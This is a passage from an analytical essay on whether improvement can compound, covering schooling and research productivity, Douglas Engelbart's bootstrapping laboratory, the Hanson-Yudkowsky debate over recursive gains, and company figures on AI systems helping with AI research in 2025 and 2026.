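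Better-educated minds may have done little for growth. Yudkowsky guessed that drugs adding five IQ points each might halve the world economy's doubling time. On Pietschnig and Voracek's figures, scores rose by nearly six times that much in the twentieth century, yet the richest large economy kept growing at about the same rate. His guess therefore looks much too high if the gains were in general ability. If they were in particular skills, the comparison is weaker, but so is the evidence that schooling improved researchers' minds.

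The other reading is that growth would have slowed without the rises in education. Jones distinguishes a balanced growth path, which an economy can follow forever, from a constant growth path, where growth is steady only because something that cannot rise forever is still rising. Each rise in education, like any one-off gain in quality, raises growth only temporarily, so education has to keep rising to keep growth steady. Without the 0.4 percentage points of annual growth that Fernald and Jones attribute to human capital, output per hour in 2007 would have been about a fifth lower.

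This second reading fits better with the evidence that ideas have become harder to find. It also implies that growth should slow as older workers retire, because schooling rose much more slowly for Americans born after 1950 than it had for their parents, and stopped rising for the most recent cohorts. Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, in *Education, Participation, and the Revival of U.S. Economic Growth*, expect education to gradually disappear as a source of growth and project that output per hour will grow by only 1.3% a year.

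A slowdown would not settle the question, however, because growth has slowed before for other reasons. Income per person grew by 2.5% a year from 1950 to 1973 but by only 1.8% from 1973 to 1995, when the education of the workforce was still rising. Under both readings, schooling was far too weak to make growth accelerate. They differ over whether it had almost no effect or helped prevent a decline. The second is more plausible, because the estimate of 0.4 percentage points would have to be almost entirely wrong for schooling not to matter.

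### Why schooling is hard to repeat

Schooling improved learned skills, including some habits of reasoning, but did not change the brain's inherited design. Governments, teachers and parents made these improvements deliberately. Many of them had been to school themselves, so in principle people improved by schooling could improve the next generation.

Pietschnig and Voracek describe one version of this loop, proposed by the psychologist Heiner Rindermann, in which better education makes a country richer and a richer country pays for better education. In another version, people who live among better reasoners may learn to reason better themselves. Either loop could have contributed to the long rise in scores. But a loop strong enough to speed itself up should have brought larger gains in each generation. Gains instead slowed after 1976, and in Norway they turned into losses.

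The first of three obstacles to keeping the loop going is that years of schooling are limited, because people have only so long to live and work. If Americans had kept adding a year of schooling per decade, a child born a century later would spend ten more years in education, and those who became researchers would make their first discoveries later. Fernald and Jones note that schooling could even rise faster than life expectancy for a long time, and nothing in their model forces it to stop rising, but in practice it levelled off.

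Each round of improvement also takes about a generation. A child who starts school under a better system needs nearly twenty years to become a teacher, and much longer to run a school or an education ministry. Yudkowsky's hypothetical generation with an average IQ of 140 would have faced the same wait before raising an even abler one.

Every learner starts from nothing. A country with four million children in each year group and thirteen years of school must provide 52 million pupil-years of teaching every year just to keep each generation as well educated as the last. Better teaching methods can spread through books and training, but every pupil still has to do the learning. Once a company has trained an AI system, by contrast, it can very cheaply copy everything the system has learned and start the next round of improvement from there.

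## The growth of organised research in the twentieth century

Mass schooling gave governments and companies far more people to hire for research. American research effort grew about 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, yet the economy's growth rate did not rise. Because the number of researchers rose much more than their individual ability did, the period is a good test of how well adding researchers can substitute for having better ones.

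### Measuring research productivity

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the most thorough attempt to measure what researchers produce. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

If 100 researchers raise technology by 2% a year, and 40 years later the same growth takes 200 researchers, research productivity has halved. To measure technology growth across the whole economy, the economists use growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from extra labour or equipment.

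"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing national spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of such graduates the money could have hired. A scientist who earns twice the average therefore counts as two people, and the total includes spending on software, music and films.

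The working-paper version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), reports that the effective number of researchers rose by 4.3% a year from the 1930s, a 23-fold increase overall. The growth rate of technology fell by a little under half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year, despite a slight recovery in the 1990s.

The idea production function allows three explanations. If each effective researcher counts as one unit of *L*, research productivity is

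g/L = δ × q^λ × L^(λ−1) / A^β

Output per researcher falls if ideas get harder to find (β above zero), if researchers duplicate work (λ below 1) or if *q* declines. With λ = 1/2, for example, a 23-fold rise in the number of researchers would cut output per researcher 4.8-fold through duplication alone. A further 8.5-fold fall would then have to come from the other two causes.

Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages, an argument the OECD illustrates with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, total agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That was a gain of 1.5% when yields were 100 bushels and 1% when they reached 150. Measured in percentages, research productivity fell by a third, although the same effort kept adding the same amount of corn.

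Bloom and colleagues partly accept this. They write that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages are the right measure for their purpose because they want to know what sustains exponential growth. The corn example also depends on which researchers one counts. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, research effort on corn and soybeans had to rise almost 24-fold to keep progress going. On that count, even a constant gain in bushels required much more research over time.

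### Chips, crops and companies

Figures for the whole economy can also mislead if the number of products keeps growing. Total research effort would then rise without speeding up progress on any one product, and research would look less productive even if researchers on each product were as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied particular technologies and firms.

| Area | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
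|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, since the early 1970s | More than 18-fold | 6.8% a year |
| Corn and soybean yields | Almost 24-fold | About 5% a year |
| Cotton and wheat yields | 6-fold to 10-fold | About 5% a year |
| Life expectancy, since 1950 | Almost 16-fold | About 5% a year |
| American companies | 2% to 5% a year | 9% to 10% a year |

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their company figures are the least reliable, but research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms they studied. It also fell in every technology they examined, so a growing number of products cannot be the main explanation for the decline.

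Computer chips are a good example because the output of research on them is easy to measure. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a growth rate of around 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took more and more researchers.

But research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because progress was so fast, and each step became only slightly harder. Dividing the 6.8% yearly fall in productivity by the 35% yearly growth in density gives an idea difficulty of only about 0.2, so after each doubling of density, engineers needed about 15% more research effort to keep the same pace. For the economy as a whole, a yearly fall of 5.1% with technology growing by about 1.7% gives the β of 3 used in earlier examples, so each doubling of technology requires eight times the effort to keep the same pace. Bloom and colleagues similarly suggest that heavy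 investment pushed chip research through its easier ideas sooner.

### Who became a researcher

A decline in researchers' average ability could explain part of the fall. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) starts from the observation that people choose their work partly according to what they are good at. If the most able candidates were already researchers in 1960, later recruits would have been weaker on average, and average ability would have fallen even if no individual researcher got worse.

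Ekerdt and Wu infer the research ability of American scientists from earnings, because nobody has tested it every decade. In their model, people decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research. Each person has a general ability that raises pay in any graduate job, and separate abilities for research and for other graduate work. Ekerdt and Wu look for the distribution of abilities that best reproduces how many people made each choice and what they earned.

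Earnings among researchers and other graduates became more unequal after 1960, as one would expect if colleges had once admitted mostly people of high ability and then began to admit a wider range of ability.

The second clue is what people who changed jobs earned before they moved. Researchers who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research had earned about 20% more than the colleagues they left behind. People on the border between research and other graduate work therefore seem to be weaker than the average researcher but stronger than the average graduate elsewhere.

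Most of the change came from the expansion of college education. Graduates rose from 10.5% of American workers in 1960 to 37% in 2017, while the share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%. Research became slightly more selective among graduates, who were a much less select group than before.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017. They give this as 0.86% a year, which is the total divided by 57 years, but the compound rate, which matches their other results, is about 1.2%. The number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year, or about 4.4-fold over the period, so total research effort adjusted for ability little more than doubled.

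The adjustment roughly halves β, the measure of idea difficulty. If technology grew by 1.5% a year, β is 2.6/1.5, or about 1.7, on the raw numbers and about 0.9 after allowing for weaker researchers. Much of the apparent increase in idea difficulty may therefore be a temporary effect of expansion, which will end when the share of people in research stops rising.

In a July 2026 appendix to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the period to 2021 and estimate the fall at 52.6%. Immigration could have offset some of it. When they assume that all pay differences between immigrant and American-born researchers reflect ability, the estimated fall from 1970 to 2021 shrinks from 37.6% to 31.7%. They treat this as an extreme case, since it would place the average immigrant at about the 95th percentile of American-born workers' research ability.

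More direct measures of ability give similar results. The appendix compares two groups of Americans who took the same military aptitude test as young people, one around 1980 and the other in the late 1990s. The scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores than those in the earlier group, while other workers showed no such change. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after a 2002 policy expanded their numbers. *Student Abilities During the Expansion of U.S. Education, 1950-2000* finds that the growth of education lowered the average ability of people with a given amount of schooling.

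The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Ekerdt and Wu assume that the whole increase in pay inequality among graduates came from a wider range of ability. If employers also began to pay more for the same differences in ability, for instance because computers made the best engineers more valuable, their method overstates the fall. As a check, they compare their results with an earlier study by Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee, which concluded that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 30% higher if their average ability had not declined. Ekerdt and Wu's model gives about 32%. This agreement supports their results for graduates in general, but it is weaker evidence about researchers.

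Their estimate also leaves out any improvement over time among people of the same inborn ability. If schooling made each researcher 0.6% better every year, as in the earlier example, average quality would have fallen by about 0.6% a year instead of 1.2%. A lower average does not mean fewer outstanding researchers, because expansion adds people without removing the best ones.

Selection continues after people enter research. *Publish or Perish (2023)*, a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, finds that more able scientists have longer publishing careers, so young researchers are less able on average than those who remain. A fast-growing workforce contains many newcomers who have not yet gone through this selection, so some of the decline in average quality should reverse when hiring slows.

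### The burden of knowledge

Researchers may also achieve less because they have more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in 2009. When knowledge grows, each generation must either study for longer or learn a smaller part of it. Narrower specialists need larger teams to solve the same problems.

Jones tested this on American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, inventors became less likely to move between fields, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade. Inventors also specialised more and relied more on teamwork in fields where they had to draw on more earlier knowledge. Surprisingly, age at first invention hardly varied between fields. Jones argues that people entering a demanding field specialise more instead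 of studying for longer.

In separate work, he found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the century than at its start, and did not make up the lost time later in their careers. If a career would otherwise have run from 25 to 65, a delay of eight years removes a fifth of it. That is a serious loss, but small beside the 41-fold fall in research productivity. Larger teams could explain more of the fall, if problems need more people and the larger teams are not simply producing better work.

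In Ekerdt and Wu's explanation, weaker recruits lower average ability only while the workforce is expanding, whereas the burden of knowledge keeps growing as long as discoveries accumulate. The two effects are hard to separate in patent data. Ekerdt and Wu report that inventors who began patenting in the 2010s received about 42% fewer citations than those who began in the 1980s, after allowing for the year, the technology and the size of the team. They interpret this as a sign of declining ability but acknowledge that the later inventors may instead have been less experienced, or have needed longer to master their fields.

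### How much exceptional researchers matter

If a few people make most of the important discoveries, average ability is a poor guide to what a research workforce can do. In 2020 the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé followed former competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils with a maximum score of 42. Each additional point was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications in later life and 4.5% more citations. A twenty-point difference would correspond to about 2.4 times as many citations.

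The gap was far wider for the rarest achievements. Agarwal and Gaulé calculated that an Olympiad gold medallist was about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten programme. This fits the model in which only the best idea counts and an abler researcher's advantage grows as ideas become rarer. A high score may also give a teenager access to better teachers, but that is unlikely to explain most of a fiftyfold difference.

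Opportunity still mattered. Competitors from low-income countries went on to produce about a third fewer publications than those from rich countries with the same scores. Countries could thus raise the quality of their researchers by finding and supporting people they currently miss, without making anyone cleverer.

Newer work also finds large differences. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, inferred how productive American researchers believed themselves to be from what they would give up for more research resources, and found a very unequal distribution. These beliefs may be wrong, but *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* uses actual careers, and finds that the MIT admissions committee's rankings of applicants to its economics doctoral programme strongly predicted their later research success. It also finds large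 differences in how much elite schools added to their students' output after allowing for these rankings, so both selection and training matter.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang tested whether others can replace an outstanding scientist by studying the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. They reported in 2010 that the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was greatest for collaborators who had worked on problems similar to the eminent scientist's, which suggests that these scientists had supplied ideas as well as laboratory space or contacts.

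A later study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen, however, found that after a star's death, scientists who had never worked with the star published more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The field as a whole did not necessarily suffer. Newcomers could replace at least part of the star's contribution, perhaps because the star had kept rival approaches out.

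In a 2016 paper, Fabian Waldinger compared how losing scientists and losing buildings affected science departments at German universities. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists in the 1930s, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings to differing degrees. Waldinger found that losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still reduced their output decades later.

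Losing leading scientists did particular damage because the departments replaced them with weaker ones. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, however, so the study measures the loss to the departments, which was greater than the loss to science as a whole.

### Numbers in place of quality

More researchers kept technology advancing even though each one contributed less to percentage growth, and the expansion probably included many people of lower ability. So a whole economy can make up for lower average ability by adding researchers, though it needs more and more of them to sustain the same growth rate.

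But this expansion never tested whether many ordinary researchers can replace the best ones, because the best ones stayed. Someone like a Fields medallist was as free to work in 2000 as in 1960, and had far more colleagues to check results, build instruments and develop applications. The deaths and dismissals come closer to a test, but they involved few people, and other scientists of similar ability were still working elsewhere.

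Evidence from people is an even weaker guide to minds beyond the human range. If each Olympiad point kept adding 4.5% to citations, a 100-point lead would bring about 80 times as many. But nobody can score that much, and citations depend partly on rank and reputation, so there is no reason to expect the pattern to continue. A more capable mind might gain much less if experiments limited the pace of research.

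It might also gain much more, because some limits hardly vary among people. Every scientist needs years to learn a field, and even the quickest cannot master every field. Benjamin Jones's findings describe the effects of this limit, but the inventors he studied all faced it, so he could not measure what would happen without it. A mind that could learn several fields in a week would escape most of the burden of knowledge, and comparing good human researchers with excellent ones does not show how much that would help.

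### More researchers and no faster growth

The main change was growth in the number of researchers and their funding. Researchers trained for longer and had much better tools, but the average ability of people entering research probably fell. Governments, universities and companies deliberately expanded research, though usually to win wars, treat diseases or sell products.

Countries could repeatedly expand their research workforce, because a richer economy can pay for more researchers. But each expansion took about a generation, and longer as knowledge grew. By Ekerdt and Wu's figures, the share of American workers who were researchers rose from about 0.6% in 1960 to 1.35% in 2017. That share could still grow a lot, but each further expansion may draw on people with less aptitude for the work.

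Growth did not speed up, although Fernald and Jones attribute more than half of American growth since 1950 to the rising share of workers in research. Once that share stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. If the population grew by 1% a year, income per person in the simplest version of Ekerdt and Wu's model would grow by about 1.1% a year in the long run, or just under 0.6% without their correction for ability. Both rates are well below the 2% that Americans have been used to.

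## Douglas Engelbart's plan to improve improvement

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart explicitly aimed to make people better at discovery, whereas governments and companies that expanded schooling and research mostly had other aims. He wanted to use computers to help people solve hard problems, and he started with his own research team so that each gain would speed up work on the next.

### The 1962 report

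Engelbart had the idea in 1951, according to his memoir for a conference on computing history (Engelbart 1986). He believed that the world's problems were growing harder faster than people were getting better at coping with them. He had serviced radar screens during the war and pictured himself at a similar screen, working with text and diagrams while colleagues joined in from other screens on the same computer. In 1959 he won a small US Air Force grant to develop the idea at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California.

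In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a long report for the Air Force, Engelbart (1962) argued that the brain is only one part of the system that solves problems, along with physical tools, language, working methods and training. Someone with all the inborn abilities of a modern person but none of this background could not drive through traffic or request a library book. Engelbart thought it unlikely that intelligence itself limited people's intellectual achievements. He therefore expected that people could make large gains without any change to their brains, comparable to the gains in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

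He also thought that changing one part would change the others. To show how much thinking depends on simple tools, he tied a brick to a pencil, tried to write with it, and asked how civilisation would have developed if people had never had a better writing tool.

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. They can often work alone, their material is already in a form a computer can handle, and they have an unusually clear test of success, which is whether the program works. Most of his researchers' work was also programming, so any tool that helped programmers would help his team build the next one. He called this the "regenerative" feature of the plan.

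For the first stage, Engelbart wanted a group of four to six people to develop tools to improve their own programming, focusing on whatever kind their research required. They should build quickly and roughly, because a rough tool could help to build a better one. He had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but he now thought a worthwhile gain would be obvious without careful measurement. If none was obvious after a year or so, the group should become more scientific. This choice saved time, but it left later writers with little evidence of how much the tools helped.

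### Three levels of work

Engelbart later described the plan as dividing all work into three levels. In *A Call to Action* he calls an organisation's daily operations the A activity, its efforts to improve them the B activity, and its efforts to improve how it improves the C activity. *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart* gives the example of a workshop where the A level makes shoes, the B level improves the shoes and the shoemaking, and the C level improves the improvers. The technology writer Patricia Seybold (1992) reports in *Doug Engelbart’s Design for Knowledge-Based Organizations* that Engelbart told her the C activity, which he also called bootstrapping, meant "getting better at getting better".

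A workshop that raises its output by 2% a year is doing useful work at the B level. If work at the C level also increased that rate by a tenth each year, it would rise from 2% to 2.2%, then 2.42%, and so on.

| Years | Output with a steady 2% improvement | Output when the improvement also grows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% higher | 13% higher |
| 20 | 49% higher | about 3 times as high |

The C activity pays off late, so a funder who judged the two workshops after five years would see little difference between them.

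### What the laboratory built

Engelbart struggled to find money. In 1961 one agency turned him down partly because it doubted he could hire good programmers around Palo Alto, far from the centres of computer expertise. Early in 1963 he won support from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, whose new head of computing research, J. C. R. Licklider, had written about close cooperation between people and computers. The first year went badly because Licklider wanted him to use a shared computer hundreds of kilometres away in Santa Monica. NASA then added money, which let the group buy its own equipment.

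The group's main product was NLS, the oN-Line System, which let people write and rearrange text on a screen, link documents to one another and choose how much detail to see. They pointed with a mouse, which the group invented. At a San Francisco conference in December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated the system for ninety minutes to about a thousand computer specialists, while colleagues at SRI, some thirty miles away, joined by video link.

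The staff wrote their plans, reports and program code in NLS, and in 1970, when the laboratory was moving to a new model of computer, they used it to rebuild NLS itself. The programmers wrote the new version inside the old one, translated it on the old machine into code for the new model, and sent that code over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to a computer of that model at the University of Utah, where they tested it. When everything worked, they could do all this from a single workstation. Engelbart recalls that the move took a "remarkably short time" and credits both the network and NLS, but he doesn't estimate how long it would otherwise have taken.

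The laboratory grew from about 18 people in 1969 to about 45 in 1976. NASA's support had ended by 1969. ARPA and an Air Force research centre funded it until 1977, but from 1974 they increasingly wanted systems for other organisations. Engelbart writes that work on his own programme virtually stopped. In 1977 SRI transferred the business to Tymshare, a computer services company, which sold the software as part of its office products.

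Engelbart's ideas spread much further than his product. Bill English, who built the first mouse and directed the technical side of the demonstration, moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where engineers adopted many of them. The mouse and on-screen windows later became standard on personal computers, and links between documents are the basis of the World Wide Web. The institute that preserves Engelbart's work still considers his larger goal unmet. In *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, it complains that research and the market took a very different path and fell far short of what he had shown to be possible.

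### Hanson's use of the case

"Engelbart as UberTool?" (2008), one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, compares Engelbart's laboratory with UberTool, a company Hanson imagined whose tools improve one another. Hanson argues that Engelbart had nearly ideal conditions for such a project. Engelbart saw early that computers, the most powerful invention of his century, were especially good at improving one another. He knew in detail what the tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Engelbart never claimed that his team could take over the world, but Hanson asks what odds of that would have been reasonable.

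Hanson gave his own answer two days later, in "Friendly Teams". He wrote that Engelbart's team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything", and that its tools did not seem to make it radically productive even at improving those tools. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and a large community of builders and users usually has to supply them.

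Hanson writes that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, but by Engelbart's account the staff was still growing in 1976. This makes the case a little stronger, since the team had more time and money than Hanson supposed.

But unlike the imaginary company UberTool, which keeps its improvements secret, Engelbart published papers and lent out films of his demonstration. In another post, Hanson lists such leaks of information among the things that keep competitors close together. A team that gives its inventions away will not gain much of a lead, however quickly it improves.

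### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied on 26 November with "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He accepts that the mouse spread everywhere but describes its effect as a slow, broad cascade that merged into ordinary economic growth. In his view, the tools did not reach the thinking, which was the part of the work that mattered.

Yudkowsky suspects that Engelbart overestimated how much of intellectual work his tools could speed up. He blames this on an assumption common among AI researchers of the time, that thinking consists mainly of handling symbols. For example, if a sixth of the effort of writing went into dealing with the typewriter, a perfect word processor would let people write 20% faster. If the true share were a tenth of that, the same word processor would speed them up by less than 2%, because finding good arguments and sentences would take as long as before. Yudkowsky also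 thinks few people could have used such tools as well as Engelbart did, and writes that no software has given an average user Engelbart's abilities.

Yudkowsky admits that he was reading between the lines of a single paper. His typewriter example is unfair to that paper, in which Engelbart proposed new methods, training and even a new language for reasoning as well as better editing. In one scene Engelbart imagines a computer that checks an argument for inconsistencies. Yudkowsky's better point is that nobody had shown that such help made people more inventive. Hanson found it hard to believe that modern tools had made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950, but neither man offered a measurement.

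Yudkowsky then borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. For tools, *k* can stand for the ratio of each gain to the gain that made it possible. Yudkowsky imagines a 50% improvement in productivity that leads to a further 10% and then 1%, after which the gains stop and the team is about 67% more productive. The table shows what happens if the first gain is 50% and *k* stays the same in every round.

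| *k* | Productivity after five rounds | Productivity in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.9 | 5.5 times | about 87 times |
| 1 | 7.6 times | no limit |

A process with *k* close to 1 can therefore transform its field even if it falls short of a runaway. Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's *k* was far below 1.

His other argument is that the laboratory was too small to speed up the technology it relied on by much. If a team produces only 1% of the progress it relies on, a 50% gain in its own productivity speeds up that progress by 0.5%. Engelbart's group bought its computers from companies that did not use NLS to design them. At a 1% share, even a *k* of 1 inside the laboratory would have amounted to about 0.01 for the technology as a whole. Yudkowsky expects an AI to escape this limit if it can take over more and more of the work that outsiders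 do.

### Computers that help to design computers

The size argument does not apply to computing as a whole, because computers help to design their successors, as Tim Tyler had objected to Yudkowsky. Another reader of the 2008 posts argued that Engelbart had more or less succeeded, since nobody could place two billion transistors on a chip without using existing chips.

Chip designers once drew circuits by hand. Now they write code that describes what a circuit should do, and software turns it into logic gates, small circuits that each perform one logical operation. Other programs arrange the gates on the chip, connect them and look for errors. Faster chips let this software handle larger designs, so the industry has a loop much like the one Engelbart wanted.

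The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a planning document that chip makers wrote jointly, estimated that one designer could complete about 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and about 91,000 in 2001, a 23-fold rise. It credited the largest single jump to reusing blocks of circuitry that engineers had already designed. Reuse is as much a working method as a piece of software, and Engelbart would have counted both kinds of improvement.

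A 23-fold rise in eleven years is about 33% a year. At the pace given earlier, about 35% a year, the number of transistors on a chip would have grown 27-fold in that time. By this rough comparison, filling a chip took slightly more designers in 2001 than in 1990, even though each designer produced far more. Nearly all of the gain went into handling more complicated chips. Better design software also doesn't make transistors smaller. Engineers who develop manufacturing processes do most of that work.

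Yudkowsky comes close to accepting this loop in "Total Nano Domination", the post that followed his reply to Hanson. He writes that some uses of computers to improve computers "verge on being repeatable", but he doubts that they can push *k* above 1. He also notes that no company or country has ever turned an early advantage in computing into a lasting lead.

### What one stalled programme can show

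Engelbart's laboratory used NLS to rebuild NLS, so the feedback was present, but nobody knows how strong it was. The 1962 plan had set aside careful measurement, so the staff could have been 20% better at programming in 1974 than in 1964, or five times better. The programme also lost control of its direction after about eleven years, which may have been long enough for only a few rounds of rebuilding.

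The case therefore fits several explanations equally well. The tools may not have helped with the hard part of the work, as Yudkowsky says, or the laboratory may have lacked the thousands of small insights Hanson describes. A strong loop could also have been lost among everyone else's work in computing, or stopped because the sponsors wanted something different. Engelbart came close to the last explanation when he wrote that nobody can blame a market for rejecting what it is not ready for.

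Engelbart's case counts against the belief that foresight and a determined team are enough to gain a lasting lead. He understood the loop, aimed at it directly and was right about which tools people would want, yet he gained no such lead. A company that promises an investor a lasting lead should have to explain why its tools would do more for its own engineers than Engelbart's did for his team.

The chip industry provides a better test of the feedback itself, because it had decades of rounds, thousands of engineers and a measurable product. The feedback helped keep progress going but was too weak to make it accelerate. This fits Yudkowsky's claim about *k* but does not confirm his reason for it. People did the creative work throughout, so the industry's history leaves open whether progress would have accelerated if computers had done that work too, as AI systems that write AI code have begun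 to do.

Engelbart's programme improved research tools and methods and the skills of the people who used them, while the brain stayed the same. The researchers made these changes themselves and, unlike most of the people in the earlier cases, made them to make later changes easier. They could repeat the step, and did so at least once. Each round took a few years, much less than the generation that schooling needs.

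The laboratory was far too small to affect economic growth. Personal computers later brought many of its ideas into offices, and American productivity grew faster for about ten years from the mid-1990s. Many economists attribute this speed-up largely to computers. Productivity growth then slowed again, as one would expect after a one-off gain.

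## AI systems doing AI research in 2025 and 2026

Engelbart's programmers used their own software to rebuild it, and AI companies now do something similar with systems that write most of the code. No company claims to have reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and build its successor without people. For now, "self-improvement" means people and current models build the next model together.

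### Who does what

A language model's abilities lie in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Current models do not rewrite their own weights, but they can help with the work around training, such as writing and debugging code, testing changes on small models and analysing the results. The company then trains a new model with the changes that worked, and its staff use that model in the next round. This loop is less direct than the one Yudkowsky imagined, in which an AI installs a better memory algorithm in itself.

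According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar division of work, in which the company's Claude models can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, while staff decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

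Many AI researchers had expected such a stage. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them from August and September 2025. Seventeen expected roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and eventually runs whole research cycles. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies, who may be better informed because they see unreleased systems but also have a stake in the outcome. The sample is not typical of the field, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and seven of the 25 were found through a literature search for terms such as "intelligence explosion".

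### What the companies counted

The main published figures come from the companies themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes one example, an index Anthropic introduced in September 2026 that gives the share of work Claude "leads".

| Measure | Result | How the company made it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote (Anthropic) | From a few per cent before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Traced lines of code in its main codebase to their author |
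| New code per engineer per day (Anthropic) | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Counted lines |
| Output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI (Anthropic) | 4 times as much | Took the median answer from 130 research staff in March 2026 |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" (Mint) | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Had its own models rate work from Slack messages and other records |
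| Working time of AI agents (OpenAI) | 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026 | Added up running time across its research organisation |
| Successful tasks of four to eight hours that needed human intervention (OpenAI) | Over half, in the six months to July 2026 | Had an AI classifier examine work sessions |

These measures all use different definitions, so they do not show which company is ahead. OpenAI, for instance, counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Both companies also use AI to judge the work of AI, and a weakness shared by the system doing the work and the system judging it can go unnoticed.

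A rise in any of these figures could reflect faster execution of a human plan, more copies of the AI at work, or better judgement about what to try. Earlier tools, including Engelbart's and those of chip designers, had already sped up execution, so better judgement from a machine would be a larger break with the past.

### Faster execution of human plans

Most of the evidence concerns how well AI systems carry out research tasks. With each model release, Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small AI model without failing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a real gain in training speed. The models can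 still be compared with each other because they all faced the same task. People set both the goal and the measure of success, so the test doesn't measure how well Claude chooses goals.

Outside tests also show AI systems improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, from March 2024, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least sixteen hours, close to the limit of what its tasks can measure.

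Finishing such tasks is not the same as speeding up research. Anthropic concedes that its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, imagines an engineer who spends half of each day on code and half on other work, with every project needing fixed amounts of both. If writing code took no time, the engineer could spend the whole day on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would take only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the ratio of code to other work has changed. People may be writing code they would once have skipped, or testing many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

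A more generous assumption is that extra code can partly replace other work, for example when a quick experiment saves a long discussion. If progress is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work, then eight times the code, with other work unchanged, gives 2.8 times the progress. The same increase in lines of code could therefore mean almost no gain or a large one, depending on how far code can replace other work.

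Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have spent four years on these fixes, so Claude made them worth doing rather than saving anyone four years.

Anthropic's term "leads" also describes execution more than judgement. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. AI "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Chan and colleagues' description is slightly stronger: AI completes the work autonomously with high-level supervision. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes AL3 as the level where AI does large parts of the work under close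 human direction. None of the work had reached AL5, where the AI would also have to identify the problem and decide what work it needs.

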